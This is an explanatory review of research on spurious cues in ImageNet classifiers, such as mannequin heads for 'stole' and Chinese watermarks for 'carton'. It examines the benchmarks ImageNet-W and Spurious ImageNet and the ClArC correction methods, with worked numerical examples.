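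Both copies were nearly as accurate on the poisoned images as on the ordinary ones. The A-ClArC copy did slightly better than the other on the poisoned images and no worse on the ordinary ones. In one example image, the A-ClArC copy's attribution map showed less relevance on the mannequin after fine-tuning, while the comparison copy partly lost relevance on the stole itself. So A-ClArC changed what the network used, but the poisoning had lowered accuracy too little for this to make much difference.

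This is the most direct test of the head that exists, and it suggests that a mannequin head rarely overrides a clearly visible object. The head could still influence the network without affecting accuracy, which depends only on the top answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a teapot gives "teapot" a logit of 15 and "stole" a logit of 3. If a mannequin head adds 8 to "stole", the answer is still "teapot". The same increase could change the answer for a photograph in which "stole" and another garment have similar logits. The test probably includes few such photographs, because most of its 100 classes have little to do with clothing.

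A cut-out head also reproduces only part of the cue. Heads in the real photographs vary in position, size and pose, and they usually sit on shoulders with a stole around them. The pasted head can also cover part of the object, which may cause some of the small loss in accuracy regardless of any link between heads and stoles.

In the same test, pasting the jigsaw pattern into every validation image made the comparison copy's accuracy collapse, and A-ClArC restored it only to about 50%. The test can therefore detect a strong cue, which makes the weak result for the mannequin head more informative. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the jigsaw pattern runs across the whole image and always looks the same, whereas a head takes up only part of the image.

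The collapse in accuracy is also doubtful evidence of a fault, since the cuts may well be what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. If so, "jigsaw puzzle" is a reasonable answer for any photograph with the pattern pasted across it, although the test counts it as an error. A mannequin head, however, is not part of a stole. This makes it the better example of a spurious cue, even though the jigsaw pattern has a much larger effect on accuracy.

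### Adding the vector to the activations

Because no single set of pixels can represent all mannequin heads, Anders and colleagues also added the cue inside the network. They used the original VGG-16 and the validation images of 100 randomly chosen classes, including "stole". They mixed each image's activations with the CAV in equal parts at layer 0 (the input), 4 or 10, then computed the logits with the remaining layers.

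The reported logits are normalized by dividing all the logits of an image by the largest absolute value among them, so they lie between −1 and 1. The table gives the averages for layer 4.

| Network and images | Correct class | "Stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary images | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Original network, vector added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| With P-ClArC, vector added | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Adding the vector cut the correct class's average score by almost half, leaving it below the score for "stole". P-ClArC then brought the scores back to nearly their original values. It had little effect on ordinary images, changing the average logits by at most 0.03.

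These numbers are scaled logits, not probabilities or shares of images. An image's top class has a value of 1 unless a negative logit has a larger magnitude. If "stole" had been the top class for every image, its average would be close to 1. Its average was 0.53, so another class may have come first in many images, possibly one that was neither "stole" nor correct. The table shows that the vector favours "stole" on average, but not how many answers it changed.

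The restoration is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same vector does both the poisoning and the correcting. Since $v$ has length 1, $(I - vv^{T})\,v = 0$, and so for any number $c$

$$h(x + c\,v) = h(x)$$

P-ClArC removes anything added along $v$, so it would cancel the poisoning just as well if $v$ stood for a dog's ear. Mixing the vector in equal parts, instead of adding it, also halves the rest of the activations, but this mostly changes the overall scale, which the normalization removes. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that one must first establish that the vector encodes something meaningful. The useful findings in the table are the rise of "stole" in the second row and the small changes on ordinary images.

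The same circularity affects their test of A-ClArC with activations. They mixed the vector into the activations of half of the training images and fine-tuned the later layers. This network did far better on activations poisoned with that vector than a copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way. For the mannequin head, layer 10 worked best, and accuracy there was almost as high as on ordinary images. This shows that the network can learn to ignore the vector, but whether it has learned to ignore mannequins depends on how well the vector represents them.

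### Whether the vector represents a mannequin head

The striking figures come from layer 4, where the linear classifier responded to the stole as well as to the head. If $v$ partly encodes the garment, adding it makes every image look a little more like a stole, so the score for "stole" would go up even if heads had no effect on the network's prediction.

Layer 10 should give a clearer result, since the vector there picks out the head almost exclusively. Adding it shifted the balance towards "stole", but the average logit of "stole" stayed below that of the correct class. Anders and colleagues attribute the difference between layers to the artifact's complexity. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because they also argue that deeper layers better represent complex cues like the mannequin head, which would lead one to expect a larger effect at layer 10.

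A simpler explanation, which would also agree with the pasting test, is that the head alone has a moderate effect and much of the effect at layer 4 comes from the garment. This is uncertain because the same amount of a vector can change one layer's activations much more than another's. Anders and colleagues compared real vectors with random ones on the coloured digits, but they report no such comparison for ImageNet. It would have helped to separate the effect of this direction from that of any disturbance of the same size.

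Adding a vector at layer 10 can have a large effect. Anders and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs of skin lesions, in which colourful band-aids appear only beside harmless moles. Adding the band-aid vector at layer 10 lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "melanocytic nevus" (a mole) from 0.51 to 0.94. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the mannequin head, because the skin-lesion task has only nine classes and moles are the largest. Still, the mannequin-head vector had no similar effect at the layer where it was cleanest.

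A vector that detects a cue well may not point in the direction the cue moves the activations. Pahde, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *PATCLARC*, attribute this to how a linear classifier handles noise. Suppose that a mannequin raises the first of two activations by 1, and that unrelated variation, such as lighting, adds the same random amount to both. The best way to detect the mannequin is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels the lighting. The classifier's weights are then proportional to (1, −1), although the mannequin moves the activations along (1, 0). Adding the weight vector to an image's activations would therefore lower the second activation, which the mannequin doesn't change.

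Pahde and colleagues propose a different vector, which they call a pattern. It is the covariance between the activations and a label for the presence of the cue, divided by the variance of the label:

$$\hat a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

In the example, this gives the correct result, (1, 0). In their tests with planted cues, A-ClArC worked better with patterns than with the older weight vectors.

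Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch in *Reactive Model Correction*. They inserted cues into images and compared the resulting change in ResNet-18's activations with weight vectors and patterns, both learned from the same existing images for each cue. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds, the weight vector scored 0.04 and the pattern scored 0.56. For a light reflection in photographs of skin, the scores were 0.33 and 0.47.

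Anders and colleagues used weight vectors. Nobody has measured the similarity for the mannequin head. It could be higher than in these two cases, but we could learn almost nothing from a vector with a similarity of 0.04 about how a real head affects the network. Measuring the similarity would require pairs of pictures identical except for the mannequin, and Pahde and colleagues note that such pairs do not exist for artifacts that occur naturally in ImageNet.

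Finally, the vector comes from photographs of stoles, but the test adds it to images of other classes. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female and computed a vector for shirt collars from photographs of men only. The vector was less precise in photographs of women, where the method wrongly identified a pearl necklace, and apparently the outline of long hair, as a collar. A direction that separates stoles with mannequins from stoles without them could similarly represent something else in a photograph of a dog.

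The best evidence that the network uses mannequin heads therefore comes from unaltered photographs. Anders and colleagues compared attribution maps for a few "stole" images containing a mannequin, before and after applying P-ClArC at layer 10. Afterward, the maps assigned less relevance to the head and more to the stole. This comparison covers too few images to estimate the size of the effect, and attribution maps have the weaknesses discussed earlier.

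### The missing measurements

None of these experiments measures how much the mannequin head helps VGG-16 recognize stoles. One could sort the 50 validation images of "stole" by whether they show a mannequin and compare accuracy between the two groups, or edit the heads out and count how many predictions change, though 50 images would give only a rough estimate. Anders and colleagues expect accuracy on ordinary validation images to fall when a network stops using such a cue, because the cue helps it classify those images.

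Their averages over 100 classes would barely show a fall in accuracy on "stole". The class supplies 50 of the 5,000 images, so even if the corrected network got every one of them wrong, overall accuracy would drop by at most one percentage point. The small changes after P-ClArC therefore suggest little overall harm to the other 99 classes, but they are little evidence of the effect on "stole", where the vector is most likely to overlap with real evidence for the class.

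Later results give some reason to worry about that overlap. Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC to suppress three artifacts in networks that classify skin lesions. On images without any of the artifacts, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 63.8% for VGG-16, from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet-18, and from 85.3% to 51.5% for the more recent EfficientNet-B0. The suppressed directions overlapped with features that the networks needed, such as pale patches of skin. These networks had few classes and lost three directions at once, so the figures do not apply to "stole", but they show that P-ClArC can reduce accuracy far more than it did on average in ImageNet.

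No one seems to have tested VGG-16 on photographs of bare mannequins. If it classified them as stoles, the head would be a harmful spurious feature in the sense defined earlier. Neuhaus and colleagues ran such tests for many other ImageNet cues, using real photographs that show the cue but not the object.

Apparently no one has published a measurement of the mannequin head's effect on an architecture newer than VGG-16. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports that other learned spurious correlations strongly affect even ViT-L/16, a large transformer, which is a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Using the heads would help any network trained on the same "stole" photographs to classify them, so newer networks may well use them too, but the effect could be much stronger or weaker.

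## The Chinese watermark on images of cartons

Many training images of the class "carton" have a line of Chinese characters across the centre. Researchers can use software to add similar characters to any photograph, which makes this artifact much easier to test than a mannequin head. They have measured its effect on dozens of networks.

According to Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), the characters name carton factories or people to contact there. They suspect the correlation comes from the web itself, presumably because many pictures of cartons there are advertisements. Anders and colleagues had already reported the watermark from their search of ImageNet, though Li and colleagues call it a new discovery. Li and colleagues' own contribution is ImageNet-W, a benchmark that measures how much a classifier relies on the watermark. They released it in 2022 and presented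 it in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) report in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* that 43.8% of "carton" training images contain a watermark or web address. In a class of 1,300 images, that would be about 570. The share with Chinese characters may be lower, since the count includes web addresses. For comparison, they report a grey border on 2.8% of "mountain bike" images.

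ResNet-50 was also tested on an easier task, choosing between "carton" and one similar class: "crate", "envelope" or "packet". Each of the three tests had 100 images, and pasting the watermark onto all of them lowered accuracy in every test. A network that answered "carton" whenever it saw the watermark would get only the cartons right.

### Cartons without the watermark

Li and colleagues found the watermark on none of the 50 validation images of "carton", although ImageNet's validation images tend to share the artifacts of the training images. This is unlikely to be chance. Even if only a tenth of the available pictures had the watermark, a random sample of 50 would have no watermarks only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). The search results may have changed by the time ImageNet's makers collected the validation images.

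ResNet-50 classifies 48% of these 50 images correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the missing watermark. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because some classes are harder than others, and a plain cardboard box looks much like a crate or a packet. Adding the watermark to the same 50 images and seeing what changes is more informative.

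### Why the position matters

Cropping often removes a watermark in the corner of a picture. The usual test procedure scales a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels shrinks to about 341 × 256, and the crop then cuts 16 pixels from the top and bottom and almost 60 from each side. This would remove a watermark of 80 × 20 pixels in the corner of the original, but would cut off at most the ends of a line of text across the centre.

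The difference can be larger in training, which usually uses random crops. A crop with half the photograph's width and half its height, placed at random inside it, always contains the centre. It contains a point one-tenth of the way in from the left and bottom edges only 4% of the time (20% horizontally and 20% vertically). A central watermark therefore appears in training much more often than one in a corner, so a network has more opportunity to learn it. This may partly explain why the corner watermark on garbage trucks had so little effect when Anders and colleagues pasted it onto other pictures.

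*ImageNet-W*, the published benchmark code by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, crops each picture before adding the watermark, so the classifier's input always includes the whole watermark.

### What ImageNet-W measures

ImageNet-W consists of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the same watermark on each. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in half-transparent white. On a 224 × 224 pixel crop, the six characters span almost the full width. Li and colleagues found that classifiers respond to such characters even when the wording is different, so they did not copy a watermark from the training images.

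The benchmark's two main measures are how much the watermark changes accuracy over all 1,000 classes and how much it changes accuracy on the 50 carton images alone. A classifier that ignored the watermark would score close to zero on both. The table gives some of the 2022 results in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Overall change | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
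| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| Published average | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

ViT-B/32 is a transformer trained on ImageNet. In a "zero-shot" test, CLIP gets no further training. It compares a picture with a short text for each class and predicts the class whose text fits best.

ResNet-50 correctly classifies 44 of 50 carton pictures (88%) with the watermark and 24 (48%) without it. The pictures are otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the watermark to recognize cartons.

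The same cue can improve accuracy on one class and reduce overall accuracy because it raises the "carton" logit in every picture. If it adds 4 to that logit, a photograph of a carton that had logits of 9 for "carton" and 11 for "crate" now has 13 for "carton" and is classified correctly. A photograph of a pencil sharpener that had 11 for the correct class and 9 for "carton" also now has 13 for "carton", so it is misclassified.

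The change in overall accuracy comes almost entirely from the other 999 classes. ResNet-50 classifies 20 more cartons correctly, which raises its overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, but its net loss of 26.7 points amounts to about 13,350 pictures. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prediction for a picture changes from "goldfish" to "carton". The watermark is therefore a harmful spurious feature, since it can lead a model to predict "carton" when no carton is present.

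### How much of the drop is due to cartons

Text across the middle of a photograph hides part of the object, so it would probably lower accuracy somewhat even for a network that had never seen a watermarked carton. To find out how much the choice of text matters, Li and colleagues tried other wordings and scripts on ResNet-50. The English word "shortcut" lowered overall accuracy by 6.4 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 8. The corresponding changes were −7.8 and +4 for Arabic script, −2.7 and +18 for Japanese, −12.3 and +34 for Korean, and −6.1 and +22 for the Chinese numerals from one to six, most of which have few strokes. The effect was strongest for characters that resemble the dense ones on the training cartons.

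These results suggest that clutter accounts for perhaps 3 to 8 points of ResNet-50's 26.7-point drop in accuracy, and that most of the rest depends on the kind of character. They also show that the main result is close to a worst case. Li and colleagues chose the wording for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect, and a different Chinese text lowered the same network's accuracy by less than a quarter as much.

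Over all validation images, the average probability that ResNet-50 gives "carton" rises from 0.07% without the watermark to about 7.6% with it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so its overall loss of 4.4 points seems to come almost entirely from clutter or from confusion with classes other than "carton".

The published average says little about classifiers in general, because it depends on which ones Li and colleagues chose. Of the 19 they list, seven are ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. These seven lose 19 points on average, and the other twelve lose about 6. (All 19 together average −10.9 and +27.3, slightly different from the published figures, which may cover a slightly different set.)

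The carton measure is coarse because each of the 50 pictures counts for two percentage points. CLIP's +12 is a net gain of six pictures, which is probably more than chance, but a four-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

Larger and more accurate models tend to lose less accuracy overall when the watermark is added, but many still gain a lot on cartons. A ViT-H/14 that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images and then trained on ImageNet's labels was 86.9% accurate on ordinary images. The watermark lowered its overall accuracy by only 3.5 points but raised its accuracy on cartons by 30. This is probably because a strong classifier usually scores one class well above the rest for other objects, but can give several similar classes close scores for a plain box, so the watermark can change its prediction to carton.

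A small overall drop is therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignores the watermark. Li and colleagues corrected a ViT-H with a method that includes random watermarks in training. The model lost only 1.1 points overall but still gained 28 on cartons.

### Watermarked cartons outside ImageNet

CLIP gains on cartons even though it did not train on ImageNet's labelled cartons. Li and colleagues found that many images of cartons in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, also have watermarks. They tested two versions of CLIP trained on LAION. A ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million images gained 12 points on cartons, and a ViT-H/14 trained on two billion gained 16. Collecting many more images did not remove the correlation, since the new images also came from the web.

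This explanation is plausible but not certain. Li and colleagues show examples from LAION but do not report how common the watermark is there. OpenAI also trained the CLIP in the table on a different dataset, which it has not released. That version and the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION both gained 12 points, or six more correct pictures out of 50, but the average probability of "carton" on those pictures rose by only 1.75 percentage points for OpenAI's version, compared with 13.8 for the LAION version. The LAION version therefore seems to associate the characters with cartons more strongly.

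Chinese-language queries probably do not fully explain how the watermark got into ImageNet, because LAION was built without those queries and also contains watermarked cartons. The queries may still have made the watermark more common in ImageNet.

### Other classes that respond to Chinese characters

ImageNet-W's second measure covers only one class. In 2023, Bykov and colleagues looked for other classes affected by watermarks. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four versions of the remaining 998. In each version, they added a random string of seven symbols at a random position in every picture. One version used Chinese characters, one Latin letters, one Hindi characters and one digits. The characters and letters came from the 20 most common in each script. They tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, ResNet-50,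 GoogLeNet and two transformers.

For every class in every network, they used the AUC, $A$, to measure how well the class's logit distinguishes watermarked pictures from ordinary ones. They counted a class as sensitive if either $A$ or $1 - A$ was high, because an AUC near 0 means that the watermark reliably lowers the logit.

The classes with the highest average AUC for Chinese characters include "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and the top averages are clearly higher than those for the other three scripts. Because the text and its position were random, the networks must have responded to something common to many Chinese characters. For some other classes, logits were consistently lower when Chinese characters were present. Nearly all of the networks had sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had up to 285 of its 1,000 outputs affected.

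That number does not mean that GoogLeNet mistakes watermarked pictures for 285 different things. Suppose the logits of "broom" on ordinary pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a watermark adds $\delta$ to each of them. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A shift of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a shift of 2 gives 0.92. But even a perfectly consistent shift changes no answers if the correct class is always far ahead. The AUC shows how consistently a class responds, while ImageNet-W shows how often the response changes an answer.

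All of a network's logits draw on the same penultimate-layer features, so a few features may make many outputs sensitive to the watermark. Training on the "carton" class favors a feature that responds to Chinese characters. A watermark will then raise the logit of any class with a sizeable positive weight on that feature and lower the logit of any class with a sizeable negative weight. Several of the networks have penultimate-layer features that detect Chinese characters almost perfectly, and these features can remain after fine-tuning for a new task.

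Bykov and colleagues conclude that "monitor", "broom" and the others rely on a spurious correlation. Their conclusion is likely right for the classes at the top of the list, which name goods that Chinese firms might well advertise with watermarked photographs. For a class further down, the response to the watermark could be a side effect of a feature the network learned mostly from cartons. Counting the watermarks in each class's training images would help distinguish between these explanations.

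Latin letters raise the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", but lettering is a core feature of these classes because web pages and book jackets normally have text on them. Chinese characters are a spurious cue for cartons, brooms and aprons because they are not part of what defines these objects. A classifier that called a goldfish a web site because someone had printed a few letters on the photograph would still be wrong, but it would be giving too much weight to a legitimate cue.

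### Tests on newer models

No ImageNet-W scores have turned up for models released in 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 adapt the watermark idea to different tests. *SwordBench* uses ten ImageNet classes and watermarks made of text associated with a class. It tests CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on images with text, and DINOv2, which is trained on images alone. To make the models more sensitive to the text, it trains them further on pictures marked with the watermark of their own class. The paper suggests that DINOv2 does not learn to attend to written hints as the other two do.

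The watermark's effect on carton predictions is different from a model reading a written hint. A model that can read may follow the meaning of a word printed on a picture, but the characters in ImageNet-W mean "shortcut" and have nothing to do with boxes. ResNet-50 had the largest overall drop of all the models listed, although it learned from images and labels alone, with no captions to teach it to read.

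*Peel, Don't Whack* adds a half-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" to photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, the watermark matched the type of bird 90% of the time, and the background matched it 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these pictures was 98.9% accurate on test pictures with the same correlations. Accuracy was 97.3% when only the watermark was misleading, 91.9% when only the background was, and 66.5% when both were. Testing the watermark alone would therefore have made its effect seem very small.

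## Objects that trigger a class in its absence

Real photographs that show a bird feeder but no hummingbird can test whether the feeder alone triggers the class. If a classifier still predicts "hummingbird", the feeder is a harmful spurious feature. Pasting a feeder into other photographs would be a less clean test because, unlike a watermark, the feeder would look out of place, and the classifier might react to the editing itself. Running the test across ImageNet requires first identifying which cues accompany each of the 1,000 classes. Two research groups did this by examining penultimate-layer features and having people make the final judgment.

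### Five features for each class

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) uses an *adversarially robust* ResNet-50, a network trained to keep its prediction the same under small worst-case changes to the image. This training lowers accuracy, and the network classifies only 57.9% of the validation images correctly, but its features more often respond to things that a person can name.

The network has too many penultimate-layer features for people to check them all for every class. Let $\bar\phi_j$ be the average value of feature $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $k$. The importance of the feature for the class is

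$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j$$

which is the average amount it adds to the class's logit. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features of each class. Earlier work had ranked features by how well they predicted the network's mistakes, but a network that gets its answers right by relying on a cue makes no mistakes that would point to the cue.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each feature. They saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the regions it responded to, and copies of the images that software had altered to strengthen the feature. The altered copies helped when a heat map was ambiguous. One map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy made the wires more prominent. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three photographs of it. They decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object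 or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most of the five chose "separate object" or "background".

Singla and Feizi first did this for 232 classes, including those that several networks classified best and worst. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they marked all five features as spurious. Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, so examining more features per class would probably have found more of them.

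In the same year, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the work to all 1,000 classes, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs. Neuhaus and colleagues report that 630 of these pairs, across 357 classes, are spurious. One feature can be spurious for several classes, so there are fewer than 630 distinct cues. Tree branches, for example, accompany both "titi", a monkey, and "junco", a bird.

### Adding noise to the cue

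To measure how much a network relies on a feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activate the feature most. In a second survey, they asked workers whether the heat maps highlighted the same thing for the images at the top and bottom of this list. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said yes.

Each image $x$ has a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1 that are highest where the feature responds. Singla and Feizi used the mask to add noise mainly to that region:

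$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a person can still easily recognize what the picture shows.

Noise on the fingers in "Band Aid" images lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 42 percentage points. Noise on the keys in "space bar" images lowered it by 46 points, and noise on the food in "plate" images lowered it by 32. Without noise, the network correctly classified 95.4% of "drake" (male duck) images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by more than 41 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than 5.

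The contrast disappears in the averages over all classes, where four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that these networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. Neuhaus and colleagues object that the tests do not show whether the cue alone can trigger the class.

Two invented networks illustrate how a test that covers a cue with noise can fail to show whether the cue triggers a class by itself. Suppose the strongest rival class always has a logit of 8, and the logit of the correct class is the sum of what the object and the cue contribute. In network A, the object contributes 6 and the cue 4. Covering the cue with noise lowers the logit from 10 to 6 and changes the answer, but the cue alone gives only 4 and doesn't trigger the class. In network B, the object contributes 10 and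 the cue 9. Covering the cue doesn't change the answer, because 10 still exceeds 8, but the cue alone also exceeds 8 and triggers the class. The noise test would flag A but not B, although only B has a harmful spurious feature.

Noise tests can still show that a network uses a cue. The evidence is fairly good for drakes, because noise on the head had so little effect. A larger region receives more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they repeated such comparisons with similar total amounts. Their broader figures are weaker evidence. They report that in 34 of the 93 classes, the accuracy drop from some spurious feature was at least 20% higher than the drop from some core feature, but a class with several core features has several chances to meet that condition. The equal average losses may only mean that noise disrupts these networks wherever it is added.

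### Splitting a logit into components

Neuhaus and colleagues look specifically for harmful features. They also start from what each feature adds to the logit, but they group features that vary together. For class $k$, let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of products $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, so that the logit is the sum of this list plus the constant $b_k$. They compute the list for every training image of the class and apply *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, each at right angles to the others.

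Let $v_1, \dots, v_D$ be these directions, each of length 1. For each direction, let $d_l(x)$ be how far the image's list lies from the class average along $v_l$, and let $s_l$ be the sum of the entries of $v_l$, which converts that distance into a change in the logit. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is the product

$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l\, d_l(x)$$

The contributions add up exactly:

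$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_l(x)$$

with $\bar f_k$ as the average logit over the class's training images.

Suppose there are only two features, and an image's products exceed the class averages by 1 and 3, so its logit is 4 above average. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the image lies 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 along the first and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 along the second. The conversion factors are 1.4 and 0.2, so the contributions are 4.2 and −0.2, which also add up to 4.

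PCA can find cues that Singla and Feizi's ranking would miss. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the logit in 15% of a class's images and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.75, so it ranks below a feature that adds 1 in every image. But PCA will pick up the first feature because its contribution varies a lot from image to image. The bird feeder is a cue of this kind. Neuhaus and colleagues found it in about 15% of the "hummingbird" training images, and part of it in another 15%. By the same reasoning, PCA would overlook a cue that was equally strong in every image of a class.

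Neuhaus and colleagues synthesized an image for each of the 128 components with the largest variance. They started from plain grey and adjusted the pixels to raise $\alpha_l$ as far as possible within a limit on the total change, equivalent to about 0.08 per value on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly. This requires a robust network, because the same procedure on an ordinary one produces meaningless noise. They used a different robust ResNet-50 from Singla and Feizi's. The image for the feeder component looks like a feeder without a bird. If the network also gives this image a high probability of "hummingbird", the cue alone is probably enough to trigger the class. They therefore kept the ten components per class whose synthetic images had the highest probability of that class.

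A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's synthetic image and at the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, all with heat maps. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions: the synthetic image showed mainly something other than the object, all five training images showed the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked these, and the two dropped the ones they disagreed about, which left 322 in 233 classes.

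### How the two lists differ

Salient ImageNet's list is almost twice as long, at least partly because its criteria are looser. Singla and Feizi accepted any spurious feature that got at least three votes out of five. Neuhaus and colleagues required two people to agree and the synthetic image to show the cue, though they checked ten candidates per class instead of five.

The lists also differ in which classes they include. Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 classes from their list for a benchmark, and Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of them, including "hummingbird", "koala", "freight car" and "tench". However, Brendel and Bethge had already found in 2019 that fingers were often strong evidence for "tench" in a different kind of network.

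Neuhaus and colleagues attribute such gaps to individual features that duplicate one another. In Singla and Feizi's network, three of the top five features for "badger" have the same five most-activating images. Four of the top five features for "groom" show nearly the same scenes, yet the workers marked three of them as spurious and one as core. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied PCA to that network, they got separate components for the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

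They compare their own method with a rival, and they picked these examples because the duplication was worst there. But their count over all 1,000 classes also shows far fewer duplicate images among the top five components than among the top five features. More variety gives a better chance of finding a cue, though it doesn't prove that the extra components are spurious. They say they also find more spurious features in Singla and Feizi's network when they use the looser criteria, but they support this with examples, not a count.

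Both lists are probably incomplete, because they include only cues that a robust ResNet-50 picked up and because, as with Spectral Relevance Analysis, cues without a location are hard to catch. Different searches can also find different cues in the same class. For "mountain bike", Neuhaus and colleagues report the forest, while Anders and colleagues had reported a grey border and a watermark.

### Photographs of the cue without the object

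To confirm that a component is harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones that show the cue but not the object. For their illustrations, they accepted a photograph only if the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) all assigned it to the class. For each cue, they checked the 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. The number that passed ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

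All four networks classify photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appear only in this class, so nothing in training discourages the mistake. Many of the 77 photographs show red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, and parts of these feeders imitate flowers, so it makes sense that the same component responds to both. Neuhaus and colleagues added feeder photographs from Flickr. In two of their examples, bees sit on a feeder, and the networks still predict "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

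Graffiti triggers "freight car" in the same way, presumably because so many photographs of freight cars include it. Eucalyptus leaves and other plants trigger "koala", even in a photograph that contains a grasshopper, which has its own class.

"Hummingbird" is arguably a reasonable label for an empty feeder, because the classifier must output one of its 1,000 classes, none of which is "bird feeder", and hummingbirds are at least related to feeders. This reasoning doesn't apply to the bees and the grasshopper, for which a correct class was available. It also doesn't justify high confidence, because a classifier could spread its probability over many classes when none of them fits.

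Water jets appear in images of both "fireboat" and "fountain", so networks classify many of ImageNet's own photographs of fountains with a jet as fireboats. Checking which classes a network confuses could reveal this error, but not the errors on empty feeders or graffiti without a train. Singla and Feizi's approach had also found the water jet.

### Spurious ImageNet and its score

Neuhaus and colleagues turned these searches into a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet. It has 75 real photographs for each of 100 cues, one cue per class. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks assigned it to the class.

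The score for a class is an AUC. It compares the 75 cue-only photographs with ImageNet's validation images of the class, using the probability that a classifier gives to the class. The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one class image and one cue-only image, in which the class image gets the higher probability. Suppose a classifier gives four class images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four cue-only images 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The class images with 0.9 and 0.8 are higher than all four cue-only images, the one with 0.6 is higher than three, and the one with 0.3 is higher than two. The class image is therefore higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.81.

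The cue-only photographs do not contain the object, so a good classifier should score close to 1. The table gives averages over the 100 classes for networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 |
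| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 |

Even VOLO-D5, a transformer and the best of these networks, ranks a photograph with the spurious cue but not the class object above a real example of the class in about 12% of pairs. More accurate networks tend to do better, but not always. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 beats both ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, which classify more validation images correctly. Networks pretrained on larger datasets usually score higher still.

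The averages hide large differences between classes. The robust ResNet-50 used for the search scores 0.332 for "bookshop" (the cue is a storefront), 0.279 for "flagpole" (a US flag) and 0.246 for "Band Aid". For "flagpole", a score below 0.5 means the network usually assigns that class a higher probability when it sees a flag without a pole than when it sees an actual flagpole.

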